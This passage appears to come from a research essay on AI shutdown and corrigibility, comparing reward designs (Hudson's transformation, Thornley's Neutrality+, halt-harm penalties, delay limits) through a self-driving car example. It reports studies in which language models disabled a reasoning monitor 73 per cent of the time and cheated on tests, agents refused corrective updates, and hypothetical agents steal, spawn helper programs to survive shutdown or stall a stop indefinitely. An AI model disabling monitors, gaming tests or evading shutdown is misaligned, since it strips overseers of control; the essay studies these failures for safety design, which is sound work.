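Hudson designed the corrigibility transformation for agents that can reach their off switch. It turns a base goal into a new goal under which the agent accepts changes sent through approved channels, including shutdown.

With every action, the agent also decides whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives, and refusing costs it nothing. A predictor estimates what the action would be worth under the base goal if the agent refused. The agent receives that estimate as its reward whichever it decides, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts:

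reward = Q(s, a with updates refused) + δ if the agent accepts.

The agent receives this reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, and gives no weight to anything later. With the earlier figures, taking the motorway and accepting stops scores 10 + δ. Refusing them scores 10, and disabling the switch first scores at most 9.95 + δ. The agent therefore leaves its switch alone and accepts stops. Hudson proves that, up to the first update signal, the transformed agent does as well on its task as the original would have.

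But Slow scores 9 + δ, so the car takes the motorway. Adding the −1000 to the base goal as a penalty for crashing after a stop order makes no difference, because the estimate assumes that the car refused the order and drove on. This assumption covers only stops that the agent could refuse, which excludes engine failures. If engines failed on 1 per cent of trips with the same consequences, the estimate would include the crashes and the car would take Slow.

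The August 2026 version of Hudson's paper calls a goal interruptible if it is corrigible and the possibility that an approved update cuts an action short never changes which actions are best. Formally, the set of best actions must be the same in the real world and in any other world that behaves identically whenever no update takes effect, however the two differ after one does. Hudson proves that the transformation always produces interruptible goals, and points out that they are desirable because people may need to stop a dangerous action partway through.

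This property rules out the caution a car needs when choosing a road. Two worlds could differ only in what happens after a stop order on the motorway. In one, the car rolls onto a hard shoulder, and in the other, it stays in its lane and a lorry hits it. The two worlds are identical on every trip that nobody interrupts, so an interruptible goal must have the same best road in both. If Fast is the best road when stopping is harmless, it must also be the best road when stopping is deadly.

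The agent is safe to interrupt in the sense that it won't resist, because it ignores what an interruption does. Hudson does not present this as a danger, but it follows directly from the definition and would hold for any other design that met the same test. Orseau and Armstrong's definition has much the same effect, because it has to hold for every possible interruption policy.

Theorem 3.5 in Hudson's paper shows that if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, every interruptible goal is "non-consequentialist", meaning that its reward depends only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the action turns out. The set is rich enough if every action has a near-copy that is more likely to trigger an update, and whose chance of doing so exceeds the total difference between the two actions in cases without an update. For example, if the action is driving a route, the near-copy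 might be driving the same route while sounding the horn outside the control room.

The proof is by contradiction. If the reward depended on results, one could change what follows an update until a worse action scored as well as the best one. That would change the set of best actions, which the definition forbids.

A car with an interruptible goal therefore cannot use rewards that arrive after a crash to learn to avoid places where stopping is dangerous. The designer has to estimate the harm in advance and include in the base goal a penalty for driving where it is high. Hudson notes an alternative in which updates take effect only after an action has ended. The goal can then be corrigible and still depend on consequences, but it is no longer interruptible.

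### Hudson's experiments

Hudson also compared the transformed agent with agents that could refuse the shutdown order, using the two versions of the grid with the shutdown tile. The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs, which is about as often as possible because the signal was sent 90 per cent of the time. A standard agent accepted in 6 and 8 per cent. Giving agents a reward of 128 for shutting down, four times the reward for reaching the target, raised this only to 9 per cent. These results are good evidence of obedience in a simple setting, but they have no bearing on halt harm because a halt did no damage anywhere on the grid.

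In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit from then on. In the version with the most fruit, standard agents picked about eight pieces of supervised fruit in 32 steps and refused the updates. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit and picked 0.3 pieces of it on average. The transformed agents took whatever fruit was nearby, and an update changed them after about two steps.

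Hudson wanted this indifference, since an agent that avoids supervision is hard to correct. But a car with the same indifference would drive as readily into places where its operators are likely to stop it as anywhere else, even if stopping there is dangerous.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using only a prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt included instructions to cheat and a warning that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. This fell to 1 per cent when the prompt included instructions to act as if they would disable the monitor, but not to do so.

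The models went on cheating in about 92 per cent of cases and almost never tried to hide it, although the monitor caught nearly every attempt and a shutdown was almost certain. The cheating did no harm because the monitor acted before any code ran. The experiment shows that models can follow an instruction to plan as if no stop will come, but it did not test what happens if the stop arrives halfway through an action.

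### Fixed weights on when the stop comes

In 2025, Elliott Thornley proposed a design based on a different assumption, that the agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length, measured in steps before shutdown. It chooses at random between courses of different lengths. Together with some further conditions, this leads to a rule he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely the different lengths are.

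Thornley compares this to people who are certain that nothing they do can affect when they die. They would have no reason to pay for safer cars, but they might still make a will, which people who thought they would never die wouldn't bother to do. Similarly, an agent that cannot affect when it is shut down may still have reason to prepare for shutdown, whereas one that assumes shutdown will never happen does not.

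The agent gives each possible run length a fixed weight and multiplies that weight by how well an action turns out if the run has that length. Suppose the weights are 1 per cent for a halt on the way and 99 per cent for a finished trip. Fast then scores −0.1 and Slow 8.9, as in the honest calculation. Disabling the switch doesn't change the weights, so disabling it and taking Fast scores −0.15. The car therefore takes Slow and leaves its switch alone, as its designers wanted.

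This depends on the weights and on whether the agent's preferences extend beyond the halt, both of which the rule leaves to the designer. If the weight on a halt is below 0.1 per cent, the car takes the motorway, however often its operators actually stop it. Thornley describes a course of events as a sequence of states and actions, and it would be natural for a developer to end the sequence when the agent stops acting, which is before the lorry arrives. If the preferences cover only what happens up to the halt, an interrupted trip counts as 0, so the car compares 9.9 with 8.91 and takes Fast. The goal then has the same gap as a log that ends when the power goes.

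Even with both choices made well, the agent ignores how its own actions affect the chance of a badly timed stop. Thornley gives the example of a choice between working and stealing, and the figures here are invented to illustrate it. An agent tries to increase its user's bank balance. Working brings in 10 if the agent finishes and nothing if someone stops it early, which happens 1 per cent of the time. Stealing brings in 20 if the agent finishes, but costs 50 if someone stops it halfway and the bank freezes the account, which happens 90 per cent of the time.

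On the true probabilities, working is worth 9.9 and stealing −43. But the agent gives a halt the same 1 per cent weight in both cases, so it values stealing at 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 50 = 19.3, and steals. Likewise, a car with this design would give only 1 per cent weight to being stopped at a busy junction, even if its manoeuvre would alarm its operators into stopping it there.

Designers have to make the agent averse to theft and alarming driving for their own sake, because restoring the true probabilities of a stop is not enough. An agent that knew stealing raises the chance of a stop from 1 to 90 per cent would also know that hiding the theft lowers it again.

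Hudson also objects that the design can reduce performance and doesn't fully ensure corrigibility, because it treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. This could also affect the harm a halt causes. Once an operator has ordered a stop, a halt is almost certain, but an agent that still gives it a weight of 1 per cent will value last-second precautions at about a hundredth of their worth.

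Thornley's method for training such agents gives them less reward for repeatedly choosing courses of action of the same length, and hides from them which lengths they chose before. He and his co-authors report that it works well on simple reinforcement learning agents. This supports the claim that developers can train an agent to be neutral about when it stops, but whether the agent will prepare for a stop is a separate question.

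### The designs on the same two roads

The table applies each design to the earlier figures, with a 1 per cent chance of a halt and a penalty of 0.05 for disabling the stop. Unless otherwise noted, the original reward includes the full harm of a halt.

| Design | Fast | Slow | Road chosen with the stop working | Does it gain by disabling the stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, with the stop recorded as the agent's action | 10 | 9 | Fast | No |
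| Unaltered Sarsa | −0.1 | 8.9 | Slow | Yes, and it then takes Fast |
| Safe Sarsa | 10 | 9 | Fast | No |
| Interrupted steps deleted, as El Mhamdi and colleagues propose | 10 | 9 | Fast | No |
| Log ends at the halt, with the rest counted as zero | 9.9 | 8.91 | Fast | Yes |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke's constant reward c | 9.9 + 0.01c | 8.91 + 0.01c | Fast | The design assumes it cannot |
| Hudson's transformation | 10 + δ | 9 + δ | Fast | No |
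| Neutrality+, with preferences that cover the aftermath | −0.1 | 8.9 | Slow | No |
| Neutrality+, with preferences that end at the halt | 9.9 | 8.91 | Fast | No |

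## Choosing a goal that values being safe to stop

Most of the designs above send the car down the motorway because they count damage only if a halt happens, and then leave halts out of the calculation. A designer can get round this by charging the agent for being in a dangerous position, whether or not anyone stops it there. Hudson leaves harmless shutdown to the base goal, and one way to handle it there is to score each plan as

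value = task reward − λ·h,

where h is the halt harm on the road the car takes, and λ (lambda) is a fixed price for each unit of it. With λ = 0.01, the two roads score

Fast: 10 − 0.01 × 1000 = 0

Slow: 9 − 0.01 × 1 = 8.99.

The car takes the road with lay-bys. It switches to the motorway only if λ falls below 1/999, or about 0.001.

The middle-lane penalty applies on every trip, interrupted or not, so it works even if the car doesn't expect a stop. It therefore also works in designs that ignore halts. Hudson's corrigibility transformation calculates each road's value as if the car will refuse any stop, but a car that refuses stops still drives in the middle lane and incurs the penalty. Fast scores 0 + δ and Slow scores 8.99 + δ. The filter that El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed deletes the crashes but keeps the motorway trips that went well, and each of those now includes a penalty of 10.

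The penalty does not remove an agent's motive to resist being stopped. An ordinary maximiser that expects a 1 per cent chance of a halt, and loses its task reward if one comes, values the slow road at 8.90 with the stop working (0.99 × 9 − 0.01) and 8.94 with the stop disabled (9 − 0.05 − 0.01). It picks the right road but still disables its off switch. The penalty therefore belongs in the base goal of a design that already removes the motive to resist.

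### What the penalty has to measure

A natural penalty is the expected damage, which is the chance of a halt multiplied by the harm. If the chance is 1 per cent, this gives the same scores as λ = 0.01 while the stop works. The table shows what happens when the agent can also give up 0.05 in reward to disable the stop, and is designed to ignore the reward it would lose to a halt.

| Plan | Penalty is 0.01 × h(s) | Penalty is the chance of a halt × h(s) |
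|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 8.99 | 8.99 |
| Disable the stop, take Fast | −0.05 | 9.95 |
| Disable the stop, take Slow | 8.94 | 8.95 |

Disabling the stop reduces the chance of a halt to zero, so the expected damage is also zero and the motorway becomes the best plan. But disabling the stop doesn't change h(s), because a car that stopped in the middle lane would be in just as much danger whether or not its switch worked. This is why h(s) leaves out the likelihood of a halt.

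A developer who looked only at ordinary trips could not tell the two penalties apart. A simple check is to disconnect the switch in a simulation, leave everything else the same, and confirm that the penalty stays the same. Carey and Everitt's caution condition passes this check because it takes the shutdown as given, so an agent can't meet it by making shutdown requests less frequent.

Designers also have to decide whether to fix h(s) in advance, which keeps the goal interruptible in Hudson's sense, or let the agent predict it. A fixed table goes out of date. If the highway authority adds a hard shoulder, the car will keep avoiding the motorway until somebody updates the table. An agent that predicts what happens after a stop would notice the new shoulder. Its goal would no longer be interruptible, but that needn't make it resist being stopped, as long as the prediction takes the stop as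 given.

### Setting λ

The honest valuation from earlier, (1 − p)U − p·h(s), can be rewritten as

(1 − p) × [U − (p/(1 − p))·h(s)].

If p is the same for every plan, an agent with λ = p/(1 − p), the odds of a halt, ranks plans exactly as the honest valuation does. For a 1 per cent chance of a halt, λ is 1/99, or about 0.0101. The designer can estimate a starting value for λ from the operators' records of how often they stop similar vehicles. After that, λ has to stay fixed, or at least be something the agent cannot influence. If λ depended on how often people stopped this particular car, the car could lower its own penalty by discouraging them from stopping it.

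For a task with many steps, the agent can incur a penalty of λ·h(s) at each step, with λ set to roughly the chance of a halt during one step. An hour in the middle lane then carries sixty times the penalty of a minute, which is right if a stop could come at any time. Because λ is a chance per step, it depends on the length of a step. If a team moves from one decision a second to ten without dividing λ by ten, its car incurs ten times the penalty for the same drive and becomes too cautious.

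If λ is too low, the penalty doesn't change the agent's choice. At λ = 0.0005, Fast scores 9.5 and Slow scores just under 9, so the car still chooses Fast. If λ is too high, the agent stops being useful. At λ = 10, Slow scores −1, so the car does better by staying parked.

Any λ between about 0.001 and 9 sends the car down the road with lay-bys. The range is much narrower for a fleet that also serves places reachable only by motorway. Such a trip scores 10 − 1000λ, so the car will set out only if λ is below 0.01. A company that wants its cars to make these trips, but to use lay-bys wherever there are any, has to keep λ between about 0.001 and 0.01. The odds of a halt, 0.0101, are just above this range. This agrees with the honest valuation of Fast, which is negative (−0.1), meaning the trip isn't worth making. If the company thinks it is worth making, it should recheck its estimates of U,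 h and p before it lowers λ to get the answer it wants.

Even so, λ is much easier to set than a reward for shutting down, which has to be exactly right. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory where people will at some point press a button to end the production of petrol cars. The agent can give up some output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for each electric car built after the press. At 2.0, the agent built cars and did not lobby. It lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and for an earlier one at 2.5. An error in λ has milder results because λ doesn't have to balance one outcome against another. If λ is off by a factor of two, the agent may choose a worse road, but it has no new reason to interfere with the stop.

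Trial and error can help when the errors do little harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tuned a similar coefficient in small simulated grids by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping whichever gave the best average performance. They could do this because each grid had a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designers wanted. A team with a good traffic simulator could stop its car at random moments and count the crashes to find out whether λ is too low. The same test on real roads could kill people.

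### A ceiling on halt harm

Designers could instead set a hard limit, so that the agent picks the best plan that never enters a state with h(s) above some ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, only Slow qualifies. Designers still have to pick the ceiling, but they don't have to decide how many minutes of driving an injury is worth. The limit also holds no matter how large the reward is. Under a penalty with λ = 0.01, by contrast, a bonus of 20 for an urgent delivery that can only arrive in time by motorway would raise Fast from 0 to 20, and the car would choose Fast.

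*Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, partly because penalties take a lot of tuning and turn firm requirements into trade-offs. It also shows that no fixed penalty can select some solutions. Suppose a third road, with refuge areas spaced far apart, is worth 9.3 and has a halt harm of 400, and the company accepts a halt harm of up to 500. A ceiling of 500 selects this road, but no value of λ does, because Slow beats it whenever λ is above 0.00075 and Fast beats it whenever λ is below 0.00117. As λ rises past 0.001, the car switches from Fast, with a halt harm of 1000, to Slow, with a halt harm of 1.

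Under the penalty, the car skips the third road because a mixture of the other two does better. A car that took Fast on two trips in five and Slow on the rest would average 9.4, with nearly the same average halt harm as on the third road. This is an objection to penalties only if 500 is a real limit, such as one set by a regulator or an insurer. If harm trades off against time at the rate λ, the third road is not the best choice.

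Krakovna and colleagues argue that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too rigid as a general rule. For example, an agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. Jobs that are dangerous only in the middle have the same problem, since a limit low enough to rule out a car with no brakes also rules out replacing the brakes. The rule also needs to cover an agent that is already over the limit, such as a car that another driver has forced into the middle lane. And because nearly any drive has a small chance of ending up somewhere dangerous, a workable limit has to allow for that chance.

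The result also depends on what "halt" means. Suppose a halt cuts all control, including steering and brakes. A car doing 80 km/h on the slow road will then run off the road at the next bend, so h(s) there might be 800 instead of 1. Any ceiling below 800 then forbids both roads, and the car stays in the garage. A penalty works little better. With λ = 0.01, Slow scores 1 and Fast scores 0, so the car has almost no reason to go out.

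The earlier figure of 1 for Slow assumed that something would steer the car into a lay-by. Designers therefore have to measure h(s) for the stopping procedure they will actually use. This might be a small separate controller that brings the car to the nearest safe place after the main system shuts down. If the controller always works, h(s) is 1 on the slow road and still 1000 on a motorway with nowhere safe to stop. But h(s) should also account for the controller's failures. If it fails once in a thousand stops, h(s) on the slow road is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 800, or about 1.8. If it fails once in ten, h(s) is about 81, and the car would have to stay at home under a ceiling of 50.

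### Errors and loopholes in the estimate

There are far too many states for a team to work out h(s) by hand, but it can train a predictor by stopping the agent at random moments in a simulator and recording the damage. However, an agent that searches for the highest score will favor states where the predictor underestimates the damage. If the training data include few tunnels and the predictor wrongly rates them as safe to stop in, the car will go out of its way to use them. An error rate averaged over all roads would hide this, so the team should check the estimates in the places the agent goes once the penalty is in force.

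Hudson describes a related problem with any predictor whose output becomes the agent's reward. A predictor trained only for accuracy can score better by steering the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two predictors compete in a zero-sum game, so that neither benefits from steering the agent this way.

The agent might also tamper with whatever reports h(s). Hudson proves that the transformed agent gains nothing by altering its own goal or the way the system evaluates it, because it receives its reward before it carries out the action. But this doesn't protect against a badly written base goal. If the base goal rewards a low reading on a danger gauge instead of low danger, breaking the gauge is a good way to achieve the goal, and the transformed agent will do it.

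A subtler loophole is that the agent can lower h(s) by creating helpers that keep running after it stops. Suppose the car's main program starts a second program that takes over driving whenever the first is shut off. Halting the first program then causes no crash, so h(s) is close to zero even in the middle lane. But halting it also no longer stops the car, which continues to its destination.

Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown also covers any agents the system has created. Under this definition, h(s) is the harm that follows when the helper stops too, so the middle lane is dangerous again. The definition has to exempt the stopping controller that the designers installed, or h(s) on the slow road goes back to 800. Someone therefore has to keep a list of what may continue running after a stop.

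Keeping that list complete is hard. Gunter and colleagues suggest counting a shutdown as safe only if the agent has created no remote subagents, but they concede that this may be difficult to quantify in practice. An extended version of Hudson's transformation penalizes any action that creates an incorrigible agent by more than the difference between the highest and lowest values the base goal can produce. This assumes that designers know which actions those are. It also doesn't cover the case where a fully corrigible helper keeps driving because the operator who stops the car doesn't know that the helper needs its own order.

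Finally, h(s) has to measure harm as people see it. If an agent that makes paperclips used its own goal to judge the harm of being halted, it would count the paperclips it failed to make but not the people its machinery hurt. No choice of λ corrects this, because those injuries add zero to h(s) and multiplying by λ leaves them at zero.

### Would a penalty on side effects be enough?

Some researchers have looked for a general penalty that makes an agent avoid unwanted changes to its surroundings without anyone listing those changes. If such a penalty also discouraged dangerous half-finished states, designers could skip much of the work of estimating h(s). Carey and Everitt suggest using such penalties to promote caution without fully specifying what people value.

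Krakovna and colleagues subtract β·d from the reward, where d measures how far the current state has moved from a baseline state, and β does the same job as λ. One of their measures of d is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. The simplest form of this measure misses the danger on the motorway, because it is calculated as if the agent will go on acting as well as it can. A working car in the middle lane can still get to all the places it could reach before, as long as nobody stops it.

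A more elaborate version, which allows for delayed effects, does detect the danger. Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would happen if the agent took an action and then did nothing, and compare this with what would happen if it skipped the action and did nothing throughout. In their model, doing nothing for a step has the same effect as being switched off for that step, so the simulation is close to the one needed for h(s). A car waiting at the entrance to the motorway stays there if it does nothing, but a lorry hits it if it joins and then does nothing, and this difference counts against joining.

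This penalty still differs from λ·h in important ways. It applies only when the agent makes things worse. Once the car is in the middle lane, doing nothing leads to a crash whether it starts now or started a step ago, so the penalty drops to about zero and an hour there adds little more than a minute. Distant harm also counts for less. With a discount of γ per idle step, a loss that begins after k idle steps has a weight of γ^k. If γ = 0.9, a crash after three steps counts at 73 per cent of its full weight, and one after thirty steps at 4 per cent. The loss of the hospital's blood samples, which take hours to spoil, would add almost nothing to the penalty. And because the measure counts all lost states equally, it may not distinguish an injured person from a dented barrier. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback.

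They also describe a case much like the car whose halt cuts all control. A car on a winding road will crash if the agent does nothing, so the agent pays no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, which the crash would have spilled anyway. They suggest comparing the car with one that keeps following the road, but find this hard to define for tasks in general. For halt harm, the designers' stopping procedure already provides a suitable comparison.

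In their experiments, the choice of baseline strongly affected what agents did. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. When it compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back so that it would break as it would have without them. Penalties that compared the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing for one step avoided both problems.

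Halt harm must also be measured against a baseline. If someone halts an automated ambulance on its way to hospital, the patient may die. An agent penalized for the full harm can keep its halt harm, h(s), low by refusing emergencies, even though the patient would also have died without an ambulance. Measuring the harm against what would have happened if the agent had never set out removes that incentive, but the assessor then has to find out whether another ambulance would have gone instead.

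A side-effect penalty does not reliably protect the off switch either. In another test, Krakovna and colleagues let agents disable a switch that would otherwise end the run early. With the never-acted baseline, agents disabled it if the penalty covered only losses of ability, probably because disabling a switch takes no ability away from the agent. They left it alone if the penalty also covered gains, but this can discourage useful changes too. The exact reachability measure is impractical outside small grids. The experiments also used a perfect simulator to predict what follows when an agent does nothing, and a designer with such a simulator for traffic could calculate h(s) directly.

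### Shutting down, retraining and trying again

Thornley's reply to the charge that agents following Neutrality+ are reckless could also be used to argue against worrying much about h(s) in advance. He argues that unless developers can fully align an agent, it will sometimes make choices they dislike under any scheme, but that his agents at least let people shut them down. The developers can then retrain the agent to care about whatever it had been ignoring, and repeat this until the recklessness does no harm. In his example of an agent that steals instead of working, retraining lowers the value of the theft to zero, and the agent works.

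Thornley sees this as a partial answer to a common worry in AI safety, that developers must get an agent's goals right at the first serious attempt because a misaligned agent won't allow a second. Gunter and colleagues similarly say that an agent that doesn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would shut it down as soon as they noticed it behaving badly.

This is persuasive for theft, because shutting the agent down ends the theft, but on the motorway the shutdown causes the damage. Retraining will make the next car choose the road with lay-bys, but it can't undo the crash that revealed the fault. If a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day, each with a 1 per cent chance of a halt, about a hundred cars would stop in live lanes on the first day. Holtman warns that discovering a loophole in an agent's goal may not be "a survivable event", and concludes that designers should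 make the base goal as safe as they can even when the agent accepts correction.

The penalty is also in tension with the reason for Thornley's design. He offers the design as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed to give an agent the values they intended. He argues that it could succeed there because simple conditions are easier to train than complex ones. An aversion to halt harm is complex because it depends on what people count as harm. Training could fail to instil it for the same reasons it failed to instil the other values, and stopping the agent would then be easy but still dangerous.

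The argument for retraining is stronger if developers don't wait for a crash. The car's preference for the motorway is visible in its logs from the first trip, long before anyone halts it there, and developers could retrain it on that evidence alone. But they need an estimate of h(s) to recognise the preference as a fault, and with that estimate they could have put the penalty in the goal before the first trip.

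## Delaying the stop until it is safe

Even a car whose goal penalizes dangerous positions will sometimes be in one when a stop order arrives. Its trip may require the motorway, or another driver may have forced it into the middle lane. Someone then has to decide how soon the car should stop. Stopping immediately causes the harm h(s), but waiting leaves an agent running that somebody wanted to stop.

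The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that the Act does not settle who may order a stop, on what evidence, or what counts as a safe state. The quoted wording also sets no time limit, so a car that drives for an hour looking for a safer place to stop might comply.

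### Four ways to stop

An operator can halt the agent at once, let it finish its current action, let it carry out a *stopping manoeuvre* (the actions that take it to a safe stopping state), or have a separate controller carry out the manoeuvre.

An immediate halt needs no cooperation from the agent, so it works even on one that has gone badly wrong. It suits machines that are safe when still. Perez gives the example of an escalator, which has a button that anyone may press, although a needless press can injure riders. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release operators are trying to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in a set order. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 provides for both kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and a category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power.

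### Waiting for the current action to end

Hudson notes that a corrigible goal can still depend on results if updates wait until the current action has ended. An order that arrives during the action then cannot affect the result, so rewarding the result gives the agent no reason to avoid the order.

Suppose each of the car's actions is a drive from one stopping place to the next. The designer can base the reward on where each drive actually ended, and the car can learn from experience that some lay-bys are usually full. But if the agent gives no weight to anything after the action, as in Hudson's transformation, it still ignores a crash that follows the halt. The designer has to penalize the car by h(s), where s is the state in which each action ends.

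In exchange, operators can no longer override an action partway through. If the car starts to drift out of its lane, the stop order waits until the drive is over. The designer also loses the transformed agent's protection against tampering with its own goal. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, only goals that ignore results keep this protection when training distorts them. Delaying updates doesn't restore the protection, because an agent can alter its goal during an action without using the approved channel.

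Whether waiting for an action to finish makes the stop safer depends on what counts as an action. If an action is a steering command that lasts a tenth of a second, the car will halt a tenth of a second later, still in the middle lane. If "drive to the airport" is a single action, the stop may be delayed by half an hour. An ordinary maximiser that can choose between long and short actions also has a reason to choose long ones, since they postpone any stop. Designers therefore need to limit how long an action can last and make sure that actions end where a halt does little harm.

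### Who carries out the manoeuvre

Gunter and colleagues study agents that choose to enter a shutdown state they could have avoided, and contrast this with work in which designers force a particular action on the agent. A stopping manoeuvre can be either chosen by the agent or forced on it.

An agent that carries out the manoeuvre itself needs an incentive to do so. Gunter and colleagues describe a design from 2016 in which every state gives a negative reward except the shutdown state, which gives zero. The agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which makes it useless for ordinary work, but a car that has been ordered to stop should behave much like this. Designers could switch the car to such a reward when the order arrives and add a penalty for halting in a dangerous state, so that it doesn't stop in the middle lane.

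The alternative is to take the choice away from the agent, as Orseau and Armstrong do. Their interruption hands control to another policy instead of freezing the agent, and that policy could park the car on the hard shoulder. They suggest that operators could also use an interruption to get a robot out of a delicate situation or to make it do a job it never learned. The interruption can begin when an operator sends a signal or when sensors detect danger, but only in ways the designers have specified, so that a passer-by can't take over the robot. In Hudson's fruit experiment, too, accepting an update replaced the agent with a separately trained policy.

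Orseau and Armstrong's training scheme is a problem for manoeuvres that last many steps, because whether the agent obeys an interruption is determined separately at each step. With the figures given earlier, the agent still ignores about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. If the drive to the shoulder takes 20 steps, the replacement policy keeps control throughout only about 22 per cent of the time (0.928 to the power of 20). Otherwise the car's ordinary policy takes back control at least once, perhaps halfway through a lane change. A team training on real roads could reduce this risk by choosing a much smaller constant c′. It could also make one decision for the whole manoeuvre, but the published proofs assume a separate decision at each step.

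### How long to wait

Let d be the number of seconds between the order and the halt. Let r be the expected harm per second of letting the agent continue, and let H(d) be the harm of halting it in the state it has reached after d seconds. The best delay is the one that minimises

r·d + H(d).

Suppose the car is in the middle lane of a motorway that, unlike the one in the opening example, has a hard shoulder. Stopping immediately causes 1000 units of harm. Braking in its lane for 10 seconds first, with hazard lights on to warn the traffic behind, reduces the harm from stopping to 100. Taking 20 seconds to reach the shoulder reduces it to 1. The table gives the total for each choice.

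| Harm per second of continuing (r) | Halt at once | Brake in lane (10 s) | Reach the shoulder (20 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1000 | 101 | **3** |
| 20 | 1000 | **300** | 401 |
| 200 | **1000** | 2100 | 4001 |

The best delay depends on why someone ordered the stop. The operator may be recalling the car for a routine software update (r = 0.1), the car's planner may have started to misjudge distances (r = 20), or the car may be driving at people (r = 200).

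Waiting longer is worthwhile as long as H falls by more than r for each extra second. H falls by 90 a second over the first 10 seconds and by 9.9 a second over the next 10. Pulling onto the shoulder is therefore best if r is below 9.9, braking in the lane if r is between 9.9 and 90, and halting immediately if r is above 90. On the motorway in the opening example, the nearest safe place might be an exit three minutes away. The car should make for the exit only if r is below about 0.6, and otherwise brake in its lane.

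To decide when to stop the car, a controller has to compare whole manoeuvres. To reach the shoulder, the car may have to cross a lane full of lorries, where stopping would briefly do more harm than in the lane it left. A controller that compared only the next second with the present one would stop the car before it set off for the shoulder.

The value of r also depends on which system is driving. If the fault is in the planner, r might be 20 while the planner is in control and 0.5 once a separate controller takes over. The total for reaching the shoulder is then 0.5 × 20 + 1 = 11, compared with 300 for the best manoeuvre the planner could perform. The advantage disappears if the fault is in a camera that the planner and the controller share.

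Operators often won't know r exactly. Suppose nine stop orders in ten are routine, with r = 0.1, and one in ten is an emergency, with r = 200. The average r is about 20. A car that can't tell the two kinds of order apart should act on that average and brake in its lane, and the average harm is then about 301. If operators gave the reason with the order, the car could drive to the shoulder in routine cases and halt at once in emergencies, which would reduce the average harm to about 103. Adding a second button marked "emergency" would prevent about two-thirds of the harm.

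Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. Thorstad also takes tests on language models as weak evidence that the models are more likely to comply when a request is clear and comes with a reason.

Sometimes the harm doesn't begin straight away. Perez cites work by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a monitor detected about 95 per cent of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. With this much warning, an operator can use those steps for a stopping manoeuvre with little harm, because r is close to zero until the violation begins.

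### An agent that never finds a safe place

The main objection to delaying a halt is that an agent that decides when stopping is safe can put it off forever. Orseau and Armstrong mention a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. An agent told to stop "when it is safe" can similarly avoid stopping, and has a reason to if it keeps earning its task reward in the meantime. The car can keep driving in the middle lane, truthfully reporting that it would be dangerous to stop there, until it reaches its destination.

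An agent that gains by continuing its task also has a reason to seek out situations where stopping it would be dangerous. If operators won't halt a car in the middle lane, such a car does best to stay there. Ending the task reward as soon as the stop order arrives removes this motive after the order, but the car still has a reason to be in the middle lane beforehand, because being there makes an order less likely.

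An agent can delay too long even if it has no wish to avoid the stop. If it sees nothing wrong with its own conduct, it will set r at zero, and the rule will then count no harm from waiting. A car that could stop on the shoulder, with a halt harm of 1, would instead drive for two hours to a depot where the harm is 0. With r = 0.1, the rule would count 720 in harm for the same drive. The person who orders the stop should therefore set r, since they have usually seen a danger that the agent hasn't.

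The agent may also misjudge H. Perez cites tests of AI models as assistants in physical settings, in which the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognised 13.4 per cent of the dangerous situations. Newer models have long since surpassed it, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. But a designer would want a recent result of the same kind before letting an agent decide whether it is safe to stop.

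### Limiting the delay

The simplest protection is a *delay limit*, the longest time allowed between the order and the halt. A timer that the agent can't reach starts when the order arrives and halts the agent when time runs out, whatever the agent reports. This caps the harm from continuing at r times the limit. The cap can still be high. With r = 200 and a limit of 20 seconds, it is 4000. The replacement policy must also take the remaining time into account. In the simpler version of Orseau and Armstrong's framework, that policy depends only on the current state, so the designers would have to make the timer part of that state.

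A delay limit can also halt a car that is still trying to stop safely. Suppose traffic keeps the car from reaching the shoulder on one attempt in fifty. If it keeps trying until the timer runs out, it halts at speed and does harm of 1000, which adds an average of 20 to the harm per stop. If it gives up after 10 seconds and spends the other 10 braking in its lane, the harm is 100, which adds an average of only 2. The manoeuvre therefore needs a fallback that the car can complete within the limit.

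The limit is a weak threat if the car is somewhere so dangerous that the operators would rather switch off the timer than let it run out. Perez observes that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, but regulators can set speed limits and the distance between trains so that the available braking is good enough. Similarly, the car could be restricted to roads where it can always stop safely within the limit. If the lay-bys on the slower road are 300 metres apart, a car doing 80 km/h can stop in the next one within about 17 seconds, so the road meets a limit of 20 seconds. The motorway in the opening example doesn't meet that limit because its exit is three minutes away.

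This restriction works even on a planner that assumes nobody will ever stop it, because the planner can no longer choose the motorway. It also rules out every trip that needs the motorway. Some jobs can't meet a short limit. Winding down a building site, for example, might take hours, and a limit of several hours leaves a lot of room for misuse.

### Letting someone else decide

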